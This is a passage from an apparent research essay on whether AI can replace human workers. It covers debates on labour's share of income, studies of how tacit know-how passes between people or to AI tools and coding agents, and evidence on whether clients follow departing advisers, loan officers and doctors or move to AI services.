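where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods, *L* is the amount of human services and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so nobody in this example cares much about human services. But there are only so many people, while machines can multiply.

Suppose *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows. What people will pay for one more unit of something depends on how much satisfaction it adds. When *K* is 1, another unit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as another unit of human service, and 9 per cent of spending goes to humans. When *K* reaches 5, people have so many machine-made goods that one more adds little satisfaction, and the human share of spending rises to 52 per cent. The share reaches 99 per cent when *K* is 10.

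Trammell doesn't expect this, for several reasons. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and flight paths for private jets. People may also keep spending on some things, however plentiful they become, because they want more than their rivals have. Examples include lawsuits, marketing and armies, all of which machines could supply.

Human services also take up the buyer's time. Suppose an hour with a human performer is worth 1 unit of satisfaction and an hour of machine-made entertainment is worth 2. People would then avoid the human performance even if it were free, just as few people today would commute on a free horse. Clients would likewise avoid the account manager if they came to feel that a twenty-minute call with her wasted their time.

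Trammell's most important objection is that the formula treats all machine-made goods as one product. Singers still receive a negligible share of income because people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, considering only the goods that existed then, might have expected people to eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. If AI can both design and make new products, people may never run out of new things to want.

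His last reason concerns the very rich. If some of them prefer owning more capital to spending, they will save more than everyone else and end up with most of the wealth. Once machines can build machines, investing that wealth will not employ anyone.

In the conversation with Patel, Imas conceded that labour's share would go to zero if new automated products appeared fast enough and variety in the human sector did not grow similarly. He called the number of new uses for computing power "the ultimate question". The evidence they discussed was mixed. The world has at least a trillion times as many transistors as it once had, yet computing has taken a shrinking share of spending, which suggests that people run out of uses for something plentiful. But Patel noted that the H100, a chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than three years ago, because better models have made computing power more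 valuable.

Imas's main reply was that such forecasts have a poor record. Two centuries ago the economist David Ricardo correctly predicted that machines would take over the jobs of his day, but he did not foresee that people would spend their savings on services that employed even more workers. Trammell could answer that those services needed people because no machine could provide them.

Imas also suggested that evolution might preserve the taste for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Evolution is too slow to matter for anyone working now, and wanting a human partner is very different from wanting a human supplier.

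Imas argued that the very rich would spend more once capital was plentiful, because returns on investment would fall, and that they mostly want other people's admiration. Patel and Trammell replied that a few rich people who kept investing instead would be enough to undermine this argument if they came to own most of the wealth. In the past, heirs and foundations broke up such fortunes, but people who lived much longer could keep theirs growing. Imas offered no counterargument.

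Singing is only one human service, so the Mongolian example is less decisive than it looks. Since the year 1000, people have also invented psychotherapy, personal training and many other services in which the human may be part of the value. The outcome depends on whether such services multiply as fast as machine-made products. Trammell grants that he could be wrong, and finds it hard to imagine people ever paying less to watch humans play football than to watch robots.

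Even if he is right about labour's share, people might still have well-paid work. He thinks wages could rise while the share falls, though he doesn't rule out wages falling to zero. If the economy grew a hundredfold and labour's share dropped from 60 to 3 per cent, total wages would still be five times what they are now.

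## Can AI learn know-how that was never written down?

If the account manager were about to retire, her employer could try to pass her know-how on to a junior or an AI agent. Studies of how people pass on unwritten know-how and what gets lost give some idea of what an AI agent would have to learn.

### How know-how passes between people

In the early 1970s, Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a gas laser known as the TEA laser. None of them got it working from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had first had contact with a laboratory that already had a working one. But the study was small, and Collins did not choose who made contact, so the scientists who sought out a successful laboratory may also have been more determined.

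In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by choosing at random who would talk to whom in an experiment at an American call centre. The salespeople there sold television, phone and internet services to people who rang in. Callers reached a salesperson at random, so everyone in a division had the same opportunities. Yet a salesperson who outsold three-quarters of her colleagues brought in about 48 per cent more revenue per call than one who outsold only a quarter.

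For four weeks, all 653 salespeople in two offices had a randomly chosen partner. The researchers assigned them, team by team, to four groups:

- One group had partners but no reason to talk to them.
- Pairs in another group met to fill in worksheets about their difficulties and each other's advice, and could meet again over a free lunch.
- A third set of pairs could earn a bonus by raising their joint sales.
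- The remaining pairs had both the meetings and the bonus.

Revenue per call rose by 24 per cent among salespeople who only had meetings and by 13 per cent among those who only had the bonus. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, the effect of the bonus had gone, but both groups that had held meetings were still selling 18 to 21 per cent more than the salespeople who had neither. Weak sellers with strong partners gained the most. The later, published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports a smaller gain from the meetings, of more than 15 per cent.

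Between 72 and 82 per cent of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or what to do when a customer had trouble with a credit check. The strong sellers could therefore put at least some of their know-how into words. Nobody had asked them to, partly because asking was awkward. One salesperson said an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues. Collins calls such know-how relational tacit knowledge, and an AI system could have collected it by reading the worksheets.

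Other know-how is useful only to two particular people. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) estimates its value by using American tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. The comparison group was the co-inventors of people with the same birth year and number of patent applications who had not died. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died were earning 4 per cent less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 per cent lower.

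The researchers ruled out general disruption at the firm as the cause by looking at colleagues who had never patented anything with the dead inventor. Survivors who had worked most closely with the inventor lost the most, and the largest part of the fall in patents came from joint inventions that could no longer happen. The pattern suggested that the value of a partnership built up over several projects rather than coming from a good match at the start.

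If the dead inventors had contributed only skills that many other people had, the survivors should have been able to replace them within eight years. But the study can't show what the partners had learned about each other, or how much of the loss was know-how rather than something else, such as trust. It also doesn't show that only a human could have replaced them. When the account manager retires, either a junior employee or an AI agent taking over would have to learn which of the plant engineer's complaints are serious.

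### Learning from the best support staff

In the 1980s, developers tried to get know-how into computers by interviewing experts and turning their answers into hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules. The resulting expert systems could help diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) notes that they had limited commercial success.

A model that learns from examples of people's work can do so without anyone interviewing them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a tool at a large company that sells business software, using data on 5,172 customer-support workers. Most of the workers were in the Philippines, and they answered technical questions from small American businesses by online chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best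 workers asked more questions before they proposed a solution.

The tool's developer took GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past support conversations, each labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to conversations by top performers. The developer then trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents. Nobody had to explain when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to the company's documents. Only the support worker could see its suggestions, and she could ignore them.

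The tool went to 1,636 workers, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Because they received it at different times, the researchers could compare changes in their work with changes among colleagues who did not have it yet. On average, the tool raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15 per cent, a gain of 0.3 from a starting point of about 2.

The gain went mainly to less skilled and newer workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems per hour, but those with more than a year's experience did not improve. Newcomers with the tool reached 2.5 problems per hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

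One would expect this if the tool passed on the habits of top performers, who would have little to learn from their own example. Outages provide better evidence. When the tool stopped working for a few minutes or hours, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they received it. The effect was small after one month and grew with time, but it was absent among workers who had mostly ignored the suggestions. The others had apparently learned something lasting, although outages were rare and the researchers could measure only how long the chats took, not whether they solved the problem.

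The most and least skilled workers also wrote more alike after they got the tool. The researchers scored how similar the two groups' messages were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. The score stayed at 0.55 among workers without the tool but rose to 0.61 among workers with it. This was a substantial change, since a worker's own messages from one month to the next scored only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive", because the topics that customers raised could also have changed.

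The tool also gave workers links to technical documents, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge that was already written down. It saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where a worker was less likely to know the answer and the right document would be especially useful. The tool probably passed on some of the top performers' habits, but the study can't show how much of the 15 per cent gain came from them.

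Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger and better controlled experiment with less impressive results. In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly chose about half of 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job and gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, but only in the opening stage of a chat.

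Workers with access to the assistant identified problems 8.2 per cent faster, and customers gave them slightly better ratings. However, their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which they did after 38 per cent of chats. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back. Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. Blind trust in the suggestions is a less likely explanation, because top workers used them less than others did.

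The weaker workers at Alibaba seem to have become faster and more pleasant to deal with, but no better at solving problems permanently. If the best workers had problem-solving know-how that the others lacked, this assistant did not pass it on.

At both companies, people still handled the conversations. The support workers at the software company followed only 38 per cent of the tool's suggestions, and in 30 to 40 per cent of chats it made none. The results therefore don't show how well the model would have done if it had answered customers by itself, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-3. The software company also sent each chat to whichever worker was free, so no customer stood to lose a regular contact who knew their history.

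### What coding agents do not notice

An AI agent that works alone has no support worker to reject its bad suggestions, so it would help if the agent knew when it was missing something. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell when this happens in software projects, where programmers follow many unwritten conventions.

Researchers gave a coding agent tasks from specialised projects, and its code passed all the tests for 19 per cent of the tasks. Giving it all the existing code that a correct solution would rely on raised this to only about 23 per cent. Having the agent explore the project and write up what it found made little further difference.

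In one task, the agent had to set up a system for searching documents and answering questions about them. The project puts every question into a standard template before searching, so the stored documents need the same template for questions to match them well. No file in the project mentions this requirement. The agent left out the template and a step that other parts of the project needed to find the right language model. Its code ran without an error but failed every test. The agent's written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap, and it never looked for the missing information.

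A junior at the bearings company would be in much the same position. He wouldn't think to ask whether a client's plant shuts in late July, but a colleague who saw him schedule a delivery for that week would probably stop him. PRAXIS, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, does something similar for coding agents:

1. It picks existing functions (small units of a program) in the project, deletes their contents and has the agent write them again.
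2. It runs the agent's version and the original on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent can revise its work up to three times. If it still fails, it gets to see the original.
3. The agent turns the differences into short lessons, with a note of when each applies and how reliable it is.
4. PRAXIS attaches the lessons to the functions they concern, and to others that depend on those functions.
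5. When an agent later opens or edits one of these functions, the lesson appears automatically.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the functions used for practice are separate from those in the final test. With PRAXIS, the agent solved 32 per cent of the tasks, compared with 27 per cent for the best rival method. Practising on just one function already helped, and the success rate kept rising as the number grew to ten. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the model:

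| Model used in the same coding agent | Tasks solved without PRAXIS | Tasks solved with PRAXIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26% | 27% |

On a second set of tasks, which involved fixing bugs in scientific software, the success rate rose from 27 to 31 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that some of this knowledge is also in the code, although they say it exists only in developers' minds. PRAXIS found the conventions by comparing the agent's work with code that followed them, so the conventions must have left traces in that code. Practice was not always necessary. When the researchers replaced it with lessons drawn directly from reading the code, the agent solved 27 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent with no lessons.

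The account manager's firm could try the same method on old enquiries by hiding which part she recommended, having an AI agent choose one, and turning the differences between its choices and hers into lessons. That should work reasonably well for choosing parts, because the order history contains her answers. It would not work for how she tells customers that a delivery will be late, unless the firm had recordings of those conversations. Even with its lessons, the coding agent failed more than half the tasks with every model, which would be far too many for an agent working unsupervised.

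### What people can state and what a model has to learn

Suppose the firm also wants an AI agent to write to clients as well as the account manager does. The firm could list what makes a good letter and grade the agent against the list, or it could train a model on letters that clients responded to well. The list would miss whatever nobody could put into words.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such lists miss in seven fields, including coding, mathematics, law and fiction. They collected 2.8 million texts and real judgements of them, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. They built three types of model to predict these judgements.

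- The simplest relied on checks that a program can run, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- The next could also use criteria that someone can state and a language model can apply, such as whether every step in a proof is justified.
- The fullest learned directly from the texts and the judgements, in addition to using the scores from the checks and criteria.

The researchers compared the models by measuring how often each one gave the higher rank to whichever of two texts people had preferred. Guessing would score 0.5. On stories from a Reddit writing forum, the model with stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792, which is 0.165 and 0.292 better than guessing. The stated criteria therefore captured 57 per cent (0.165/0.292) of what the full model could predict, and the full model had to learn the other 43 per cent from examples. After allowing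 for criteria they might have missed and for misleading clues in the data, Spangher and colleagues put the share learned from examples at 34 to 43 per cent.

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, stated criteria generally captured at least 85 per cent of what the full model could predict, although the gap reached 28 per cent on some coding tasks and 26 per cent on some mathematical ones. In humour, fiction and academic peer review, they captured between 61 and 85 per cent. Checks that a program could run captured between 13 and 80 per cent, depending on the field. Stated criteria captured about 85 per cent of what made jokes popular on Reddit, even though the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

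Crowds' judgements were harder to put into words than those of experts who picked a few winners. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement. This fits Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a group, but the correlation was only moderate (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match) and was based on 28 tasks.

Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap, but searching for more criteria, rewording them and using better models to apply them all failed to close it. Two people who read texts with large gaps often pointed to clear writing, a surprising twist or a new idea, qualities that readers can name easily but find hard to define. The researchers do not claim, however, that the gap consists of tacit knowledge.

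The results support Autor's view that AI can pick up tacit knowledge from examples. The full model was small by current standards, with about 8 billion weights, yet it learned things that the best available list of criteria missed. When the two models disagreed about which of a group of papers would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the one with stated criteria. For accepted answers to mathematical questions, the ratio was only 1.4.

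But these percentages are shares of what the full model learned, so they leave out anything in people's judgements that it missed. If readers valued something in a story that no model could detect, it would count as noise or personal taste. The study therefore can't show how much know-how AI is still unable to learn. Spangher and colleagues speculate that AI may never surpass people in fields such as creative writing, but their measurements don't test this.

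Their results also suggest that an employer could lose something by grading an AI agent only against a checklist. The researchers had both models choose the best text from a set that was mostly written by AI. The full model's choices ranked at about the 70th percentile on the stated criteria, while the choices of the model with stated criteria ranked at about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. The difference is modest, and nobody asked human readers which texts were better. Still, the account manager's firm would probably do better to judge the agent's letters by how clients respond as well as by a checklist.

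### Sorting know-how by the traces it leaves

Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why people leave it unspoken. For an AI agent, it seems to matter more whether that knowledge leaves a record somebody can collect.

Some know-how, such as how the account manager chooses parts, is visible in records even though nobody can explain it. The evidence that AI can learn this kind of know-how is fairly strong. It comes from different kinds of work, and researchers tested PRAXIS and the preference models on new examples. However, none of the systems took over a whole job, and most learned from large numbers of past cases with known outcomes, which a small supplier may not have. PRAXIS needed far fewer cases, but it had working code to compare each attempt with.

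Other know-how, such as the client's July shutdown, goes unrecorded until someone asks about it or watches the person at work. The call-centre experiment is strong evidence that people can draw such knowledge out of one another, and that some of it can be written on a worksheet. It is less certain whether an AI agent can then use it as well as a colleague could.

Yahoo turned its engineers' knowledge of company procedures into 87 "skills", packages of instructions that an AI agent can read when it needs them. In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026) surveyed 67 engineers there, who reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The engineers estimated the savings themselves, and Bakal works for Yahoo. He also cites research in which files of background information made coding agents less successful, so writing know-how down is not enough if the result is badly organised.

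The expert systems of the 1980s are another reason for caution. Their success was limited, possibly in part because experts can't mention what they don't realise they know. Interviews also depend on experts being willing to share. Watching experts work, as a junior would, might reveal more. None of these studies tried that with an AI agent, so the case for learning by observation rests mostly on how well people do it.

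The hardest know-how to collect leaves no usable record. For example, when an offended client starts ordering less, the only warning may be a change in his voice that the account manager notices on the phone. The study of co-inventors suggests that what two people learn by working together can be very valuable, but it provides no evidence about whether AI could learn it. Researchers would struggle to find out, because without a record of what the person did and whether it worked, they have nothing to train or test a model on.

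Recording more calls would shrink this category, because a model could then connect the change in the client's voice with the later fall in his orders. But a recording can't contain what the client and a new supplier have yet to learn about each other. An AI agent would have to build that knowledge by serving the client, as a person would, and none of these studies followed an agent long enough to see whether it could.

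## Do clients stay with the person or with the firm?

The account manager's employer might worry more about losing her clients than about losing her know-how. As long as she stays in her job, nobody can tell whether they are loyal to her, loyal to the firm or just avoiding switching costs. Researchers look for an event that separates a worker from her clients, or that frees clients to follow her, and measure how much business leaves the firm. Because some clients leave every year anyway, they compare these clients with others whose circumstances did not change. Ideally, the event is unrelated to how satisfied the clients were. If a worker resigns because her clients are already leaving, their departure is not evidence that they were loyal to her.

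### Advisers who could take their clients with them

The best evidence on client portability (the share of clients, or of their business, that follows a worker to a new firm) comes from American financial advisers. They typically earn a percentage of the fees and commissions their clients pay, so they lose income if they move without those clients. As Tharp explains on the financial-planning website Kitces.com, brokerage firms used to treat client information as a trade secret, and an adviser who took it risked a lawsuit. In 2004, Smith Barney, Merrill Lynch and UBS signed the Broker Protocol, which let departing advisers take their clients' names and contact details. It protected an adviser only if both her old and new firms had signed. More than 1,500 firms eventually joined, at different times.

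*Unlocking clients* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2021) compared firms before and after they joined the protocol, using records on all registered advisers from 2007 to 2016. Joining did not make a firm's advisers more likely to leave overall, but it made them about 50 per cent more likely to leave for another member and less likely to leave for a non-member. The increase in moves to other members was about twice as large in states that enforce non-compete agreements, where protection from lawsuits matters most. Advisers evidently chose their next employer partly by whether they could bring their clients.

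The researchers had no data on individual advisers' clients, so it was harder to estimate how many clients followed a departing adviser. But they knew how much money each firm managed in total each year. Suppose a firm has 100 advisers who each manage $10 million. If one leaves and all her clients follow, the firm loses 1 per cent of its assets, and if only half follow, it loses 0.5 per cent. When advisers moved between two members of the protocol, a firm that lost 1 per cent of its advisers lost about 0.8 per cent of its assets.

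Some of that loss may have had other causes, since clients of a firm in trouble might leave even if their advisers stayed. But about half of it appeared only when both firms belonged to the protocol. Gurun and colleagues attribute that half to clients following their advisers, and conclude from this that about 40 per cent of client assets follow an adviser who is free to take them.

They consider this a lower bound, because some clients would follow an adviser even without the protocol. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 71 per cent. Counting client accounts gives nearly the same estimate as measuring their value, which makes the figure somewhat more believable. The study can't show why the other clients stayed. They may have trusted the firm or disliked paperwork, or the adviser may not have invited them to move.

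Once clients could leave with an adviser, firms became less willing to dismiss her. The researchers could not observe dismissals, so they counted advisers who left a firm and then spent at least 90 days out of work. At firms with 100 or more advisers, misconduct normally raised the chance of such a departure by about 23 per cent, but it no longer did so after a firm joined the protocol. The share of advisers at these firms who committed misconduct in a given year also rose by about 40 per cent, from roughly 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. Client loyalty gave advisers leverage over their employers, and some advisers seem to have used it at the clients' expense.

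Clients also paid higher fees after their firm joined. Gurun and colleagues had data on fees for about 75 large brokerage firms a year, which charged an average of 1 per cent of the assets they managed. Fees did not change significantly in the year a firm joined, but they were 0.14 percentage points higher in the second year and 0.18 points higher from the third. On a portfolio of $500,000, the later increase comes to $900 a year. Firms may have raised fees to compensate for the risk of losing clients, or because they realised that clients who trust their adviser will accept higher fees. Since firms chose when to join, other changes they made at the time could explain part of the increase.

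Chris Clifford and William Gerken studied the same agreement and viewed it more favourably. They treat the client relationship as a kind of property, which an adviser has more reason to look after if she can take it with her. According to Tharp's summary of their results, customer disputes fell by 42 per cent after a firm joined the protocol. The odds that an adviser would obtain a licence useful at any firm rose by 27 per cent, while the odds that she would qualify as a supervisor, which requires learning her own firm's procedures, fell by 51 per cent. Firms had higher adviser turnover, but their revenue rose by 6 per cent and the assets they managed by 30 per cent.

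Clifford and Gerken found fewer disputes and Gurun and colleagues found more misconduct, but the two studies counted different things. Clifford and Gerken included complaints that clients later withdrew, that were still pending or that came to nothing. Gurun and colleagues left out cases in which the adviser had done nothing wrong. When they counted every complaint, they found no significant change, though there was weak evidence that unfounded complaints became rarer. They also describe the fall in complaints in the 2019 version of Clifford and Gerken's paper as statistically weak.

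Both findings could be true if advisers became better at keeping clients happy without becoming more honest. The evidence that ownership changes what advisers invest in is more convincing than the evidence that clients benefit. The evidence on investment also fits Baker and colleagues' model of how owning an asset changes a worker's effort.

### What the bank loses when a loan officer leaves

When a loan officer goes into hospital, her clients can't follow her, so her absence shows how much the relationship was worth to the bank rather than how many clients she could take away. In *Do Relationships Matter?*, Drexler and Schoar (2014) followed 187,000 small-business borrowers and 480 loan officers at BancoEstado, a Chilean bank, from 2006 to 2008. New clients went to whichever officer at the branch was free and usually stayed with that officer. The bank had little hope of seizing a borrower's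 assets, so it relied on the officer's estimate of what each client could repay. Much of the information behind that estimate was not in any formal record.

While their usual officer was away, clients were 19.7 per cent less likely to get a new loan in a given month. This was partly because they applied 13.3 per cent less often and partly because the bank approved fewer applications. They were also 21.5 per cent more likely to miss a payment. But the effects depended on why the officer was absent, as the table shows. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

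| Reason for absence | Officers | New loan from BancoEstado | Loan from another bank | Missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual monthly rate | | 6.0% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| Sickness | 32 | −1.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.0 | No significant change | +0.8 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.8 | No significant change | +0.9 |
| Resignation | 15 | Minimal change | No significant change | +1.2 |

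BancoEstado officers who fell seriously ill had no chance to brief a replacement, and their clients turned to other banks. Those banks were willing to lend to them, so BancoEstado was probably losing good customers. Officers who resigned, usually after an offer from a competitor, gave a few weeks' notice. They had reason to hand over properly because the industry was small and they did not want a reputation for stealing clients. Their clients kept borrowing from BancoEstado at about the same rate as before.

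If these clients had cared mainly about the officer, some of them should have left when she did. They seem to have needed someone at the bank who knew their business, and a departing officer could apparently pass on enough of what she knew. But there were only 15 resignations, so this is far from certain. Dismissals are harder to interpret, because some of the dismissed officers had probably been making bad loans that their successors refused to renew.

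Missed payments rose even after resignations. Drexler and Schoar suggest this may have been a temporary adjustment problem, since outright defaults did not increase. Borrowers may also find it easier to let down someone they don't know. In the experiment in *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India*, Schoar had some small-business borrowers get regular calls from one assigned manager, while others heard from a manager picked at random from a small team. Both groups repaid much better than the remaining borrowers and were more satisfied with the bank. Personal contact seems to have helped even when it came from different people.

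### Paying for whom someone knows

A Washington lobbyist's clients may be paying for her knowledge of how Congress works or for her access to a particular politician. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist keeps her knowledge, but her connection loses most of its value. Her revenue immediately falls by 24 per cent and stays lower for a long time. The working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), adds that revenue had not already been falling and that the drop also occurred when senators left unexpectedly.

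About a quarter of the revenue therefore depended on one relationship with someone other than the client. The rest may have come from know-how, other contacts or clients who had not yet left. The account manager also has relationships with people who are not her clients, such as her warehouse colleagues. If software took over the warehouse and allocated stock by fixed rules, she would still know as much about bearings but would have less to offer her clients.

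### Doctors, and practices that share their patients

Patients often lose a doctor for reasons that have little to do with them, such as retirement. I.M. Matters' *Losing a primary care physician led to more use of specialty, urgent…* (2020) reports on an American study of 359,470 older patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. In the year after their doctor stopped practising, patients made 18.4 per cent fewer primary care visits and 6.2 per cent more specialist visits than patients who kept their doctor. Where the doctor had worked alone, primary care visits fell by 21.5 per cent.

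Patients' health can suffer too. Sabety (2023), in *The value of relationships in healthcare*, found that mortality rose by 4 per cent and hospital admissions by 3 per cent after patients lost a doctor they had seen for a long time. These harms increased with the length of the relationship, which suggests that the doctors knew things about their patients that they could not pass on to other doctors. Schwab (2023), in *The Value of Specific Knowledge*, studied military deployments, which take doctors away almost at random, and found that the cost of treating their patients rose by 3 to 5 per cent.

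Patients in Germany whose general practitioner resigned took only 1.1 quarters on average to find a new one, according to *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization* (Monsees and Westphal, 2025). Yet they remained about 5 per cent less likely to see a general practitioner in any given quarter, and doctors diagnosed fewer cases of diabetes and heart failure among them. Difficulty finding a new doctor therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the harm. The new doctors had more patients and ran fewer tests, so some of it may have come from overwork rather than the loss of a relationship.

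*Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) could separate those two causes. It studied 323 departures of doctors in southern Sweden, where people register with a group practice rather than a doctor. Any doctor in the practice can read a patient's records, and patients are used to seeing several doctors. Even so, the 21,737 patients in the study had made 74 per cent of their visits to their main doctor before that doctor left.

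The researchers compared patients whose main doctor had left with patients at practices where nobody had left, and with patients at the same practice who had never met the departing doctor. These last patients faced the same staff shortage but kept their own doctor. Losing their main doctor made almost no difference to how much care patients used, and the small changes came mostly from the shortage. This was true even for patients who had nearly always seen the same doctor.

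A firm that wants to keep its clients when someone leaves can therefore make them less dependent on one person by having several people serve each client and by keeping good records. A change of doctor can also help the patient. Ellegård and colleagues cite studies from other countries in which a doctor's departure sped up the diagnosis of cancer or chronic disease, sometimes because a new doctor examined the patient afresh.

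Following a person can also be inconvenient. When a clinic near Baltimore closed, patients could follow their doctor to a practice 11 miles away or switch to a new doctor at an affiliated clinic 2 miles away. *Patient Factors Associated With Following a Relocated Primary Care Provider* (2009) compares patients over 60 who made each choice. More than 85 per cent of both groups had been with their doctor for over two years. Those who switched were more likely to live alone or be in poor health. Patients who overestimated the drive to the farther practice by at least ten minutes, compared with an online map, had about four times the odds of switching. The study sampled equal numbers from each group, so it can't show what share of patients followed their doctor, but misjudging the drive may have been enough to make some of them switch.

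### When the alternative is a machine

In all of these studies, clients who changed provider were choosing between one human and another, which limits what the results can show about AI. A client who stayed with a brokerage firm after her adviser left got another human adviser. She may have been loyal to the firm, or she may have been content with any competent person, in which case she might leave if the firm gave her account to an AI agent. The studies also provide little evidence about price. Human advisers charge broadly similar fees, so clients rarely had to give up a large saving to stay with their adviser.

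Suppose a client has $500,000 invested. A human adviser charges her 1 per cent a year, or $5,000, and an AI service would charge 0.25 per cent, or $1,250. Switching would save her $3,750 a year, or $18,750 over five years. If she pays at the start of each year and a dollar next year is worth 95 cents to her now, the five-year saving is worth about $17,000 today. If both services invest equally well and she cares only about the next five years, she stays only if avoiding the switch is worth more to her than that.

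Switching could mean paying tax on investments she has to sell, spending time on paperwork and risking a mistake by the new service. She would also lose her adviser's knowledge of her family and her plans. If she values dealing with a person, she would lose that benefit every year, not just once. Over five years, with one-off costs of $5,000, she would stay if having a human adviser were worth more than $2,750 a year to her, because 5 × $2,750 + $5,000 = $18,750, which is what she would save by switching. Over 20 years the saving grows to $75,000 before discounting, so the $5,000 would hardly affect her decision.

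A new client has no existing adviser to leave, so she would choose the human only if she thought the adviser was worth an extra $3,750 a year, or 0.75 per cent of her portfolio. An adviser who improved her returns by that much would cover the difference. Gurun and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisers failed to deliver tangible benefits, which suggests that many would not improve returns enough. They might still be worth the money if they reassured a client who would otherwise sell everything in a crash, though an AI service could try to do that too.

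The saving also grows with the size of the portfolio. At the same percentages, a client with $50,000 would save $375 a year and one with $5 million would save $37,500, though the second client's paperwork is unlikely to take a hundred times as long. The richest clients therefore have the strongest financial reason to leave, and they may also be less wary of AI. InvestmentNews' *The advisory industry may be all-in on AI, but client skepticism lingers* reports a survey by the research firm Cerulli in which 44 per cent of American investors with more than $5 million were comfortable with AI tools as part of their relationship with an adviser, compared with 34 per cent of those with $1 million to $2 million. However, investors who are comfortable with an adviser using AI may still be unwilling to do without the adviser.

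### How many clients have moved so far

Few clients seem to have left a human adviser for AI, though many use it. *Advisers say clients are using AI tools to support advice* (Jones, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 175 British advisers, in which 63 per cent said clients were using AI tools on their own but only 2 per cent had lost business. This is the closest thing to evidence on whether clients actually leave, but it is weak. The survey came from Wealthtime, a company that serves advisers, and an adviser may not know why a client left or whether a client who stayed has put new savings elsewhere.

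A different problem with surveys of clients is that they can miss people who have already left. In *Clients are already using AI to research finances*, Karlson reports that 75 per cent of 1,001 American investors used AI at least occasionally for financial questions. She takes this as a sign that AI use often goes along with a stronger relationship with an adviser. But the survey, by the investment company Betterment, included only people who currently had an adviser, so it left out anyone who had already replaced theirs with a chatbot.

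Clients also consider leaving far more often than they leave. In the same survey, 53 per cent of investors from Generation Z, the youngest adults, had seriously considered changing advisers, but InvestmentNews' *Gen Z trails all generations in advisor loyalty, survey finds* (2026) reports that only 18 per cent had done so. These figures cover changing advisers in general, not moving to AI.

People's stated trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to what they will do, and surveys of that trust disagree. *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) describes a study of more than 2,100 American investors in which trust in advice from AI alone was falling and demand for human guidance was growing in every generation. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, co-sponsored the study. McKinsey's *Five client-led shifts reshaping European wealth management*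 finds that distrust of robo-advisers (automated investment services) has declined in Europe since McKinsey's previous survey.

Many clients seem to want both a person and a machine. In research by the software company Avaloq, only 7 per cent of British investors would be comfortable relying entirely on AI for investment advice, while 38 per cent would support a mixture of AI and human advice (cited in Baxter, *AI 'trust gap' causing uptake of robo-advisers to remain limited*). Only 6 per cent of affluent and wealthier clients worldwide used a robo-adviser. The fund manager Vanguard concluded that using chatbots appears to make people value human advisers more (Almazora, 2026, *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard*). Vanguard sells financial advice, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

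Clients may keep an adviser without relying on her. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) describes a study by Evergreen.ai, an AI advice app, in which people who already paid for advice were the most likely to act on a chatbot's answer without checking it. Evergreen.ai also has a commercial interest in the subject. But if the finding is right, clients could hand more and more decisions to AI while still paying a human adviser, and the change would not show up in the number of lost accounts until clients began to question the fee.

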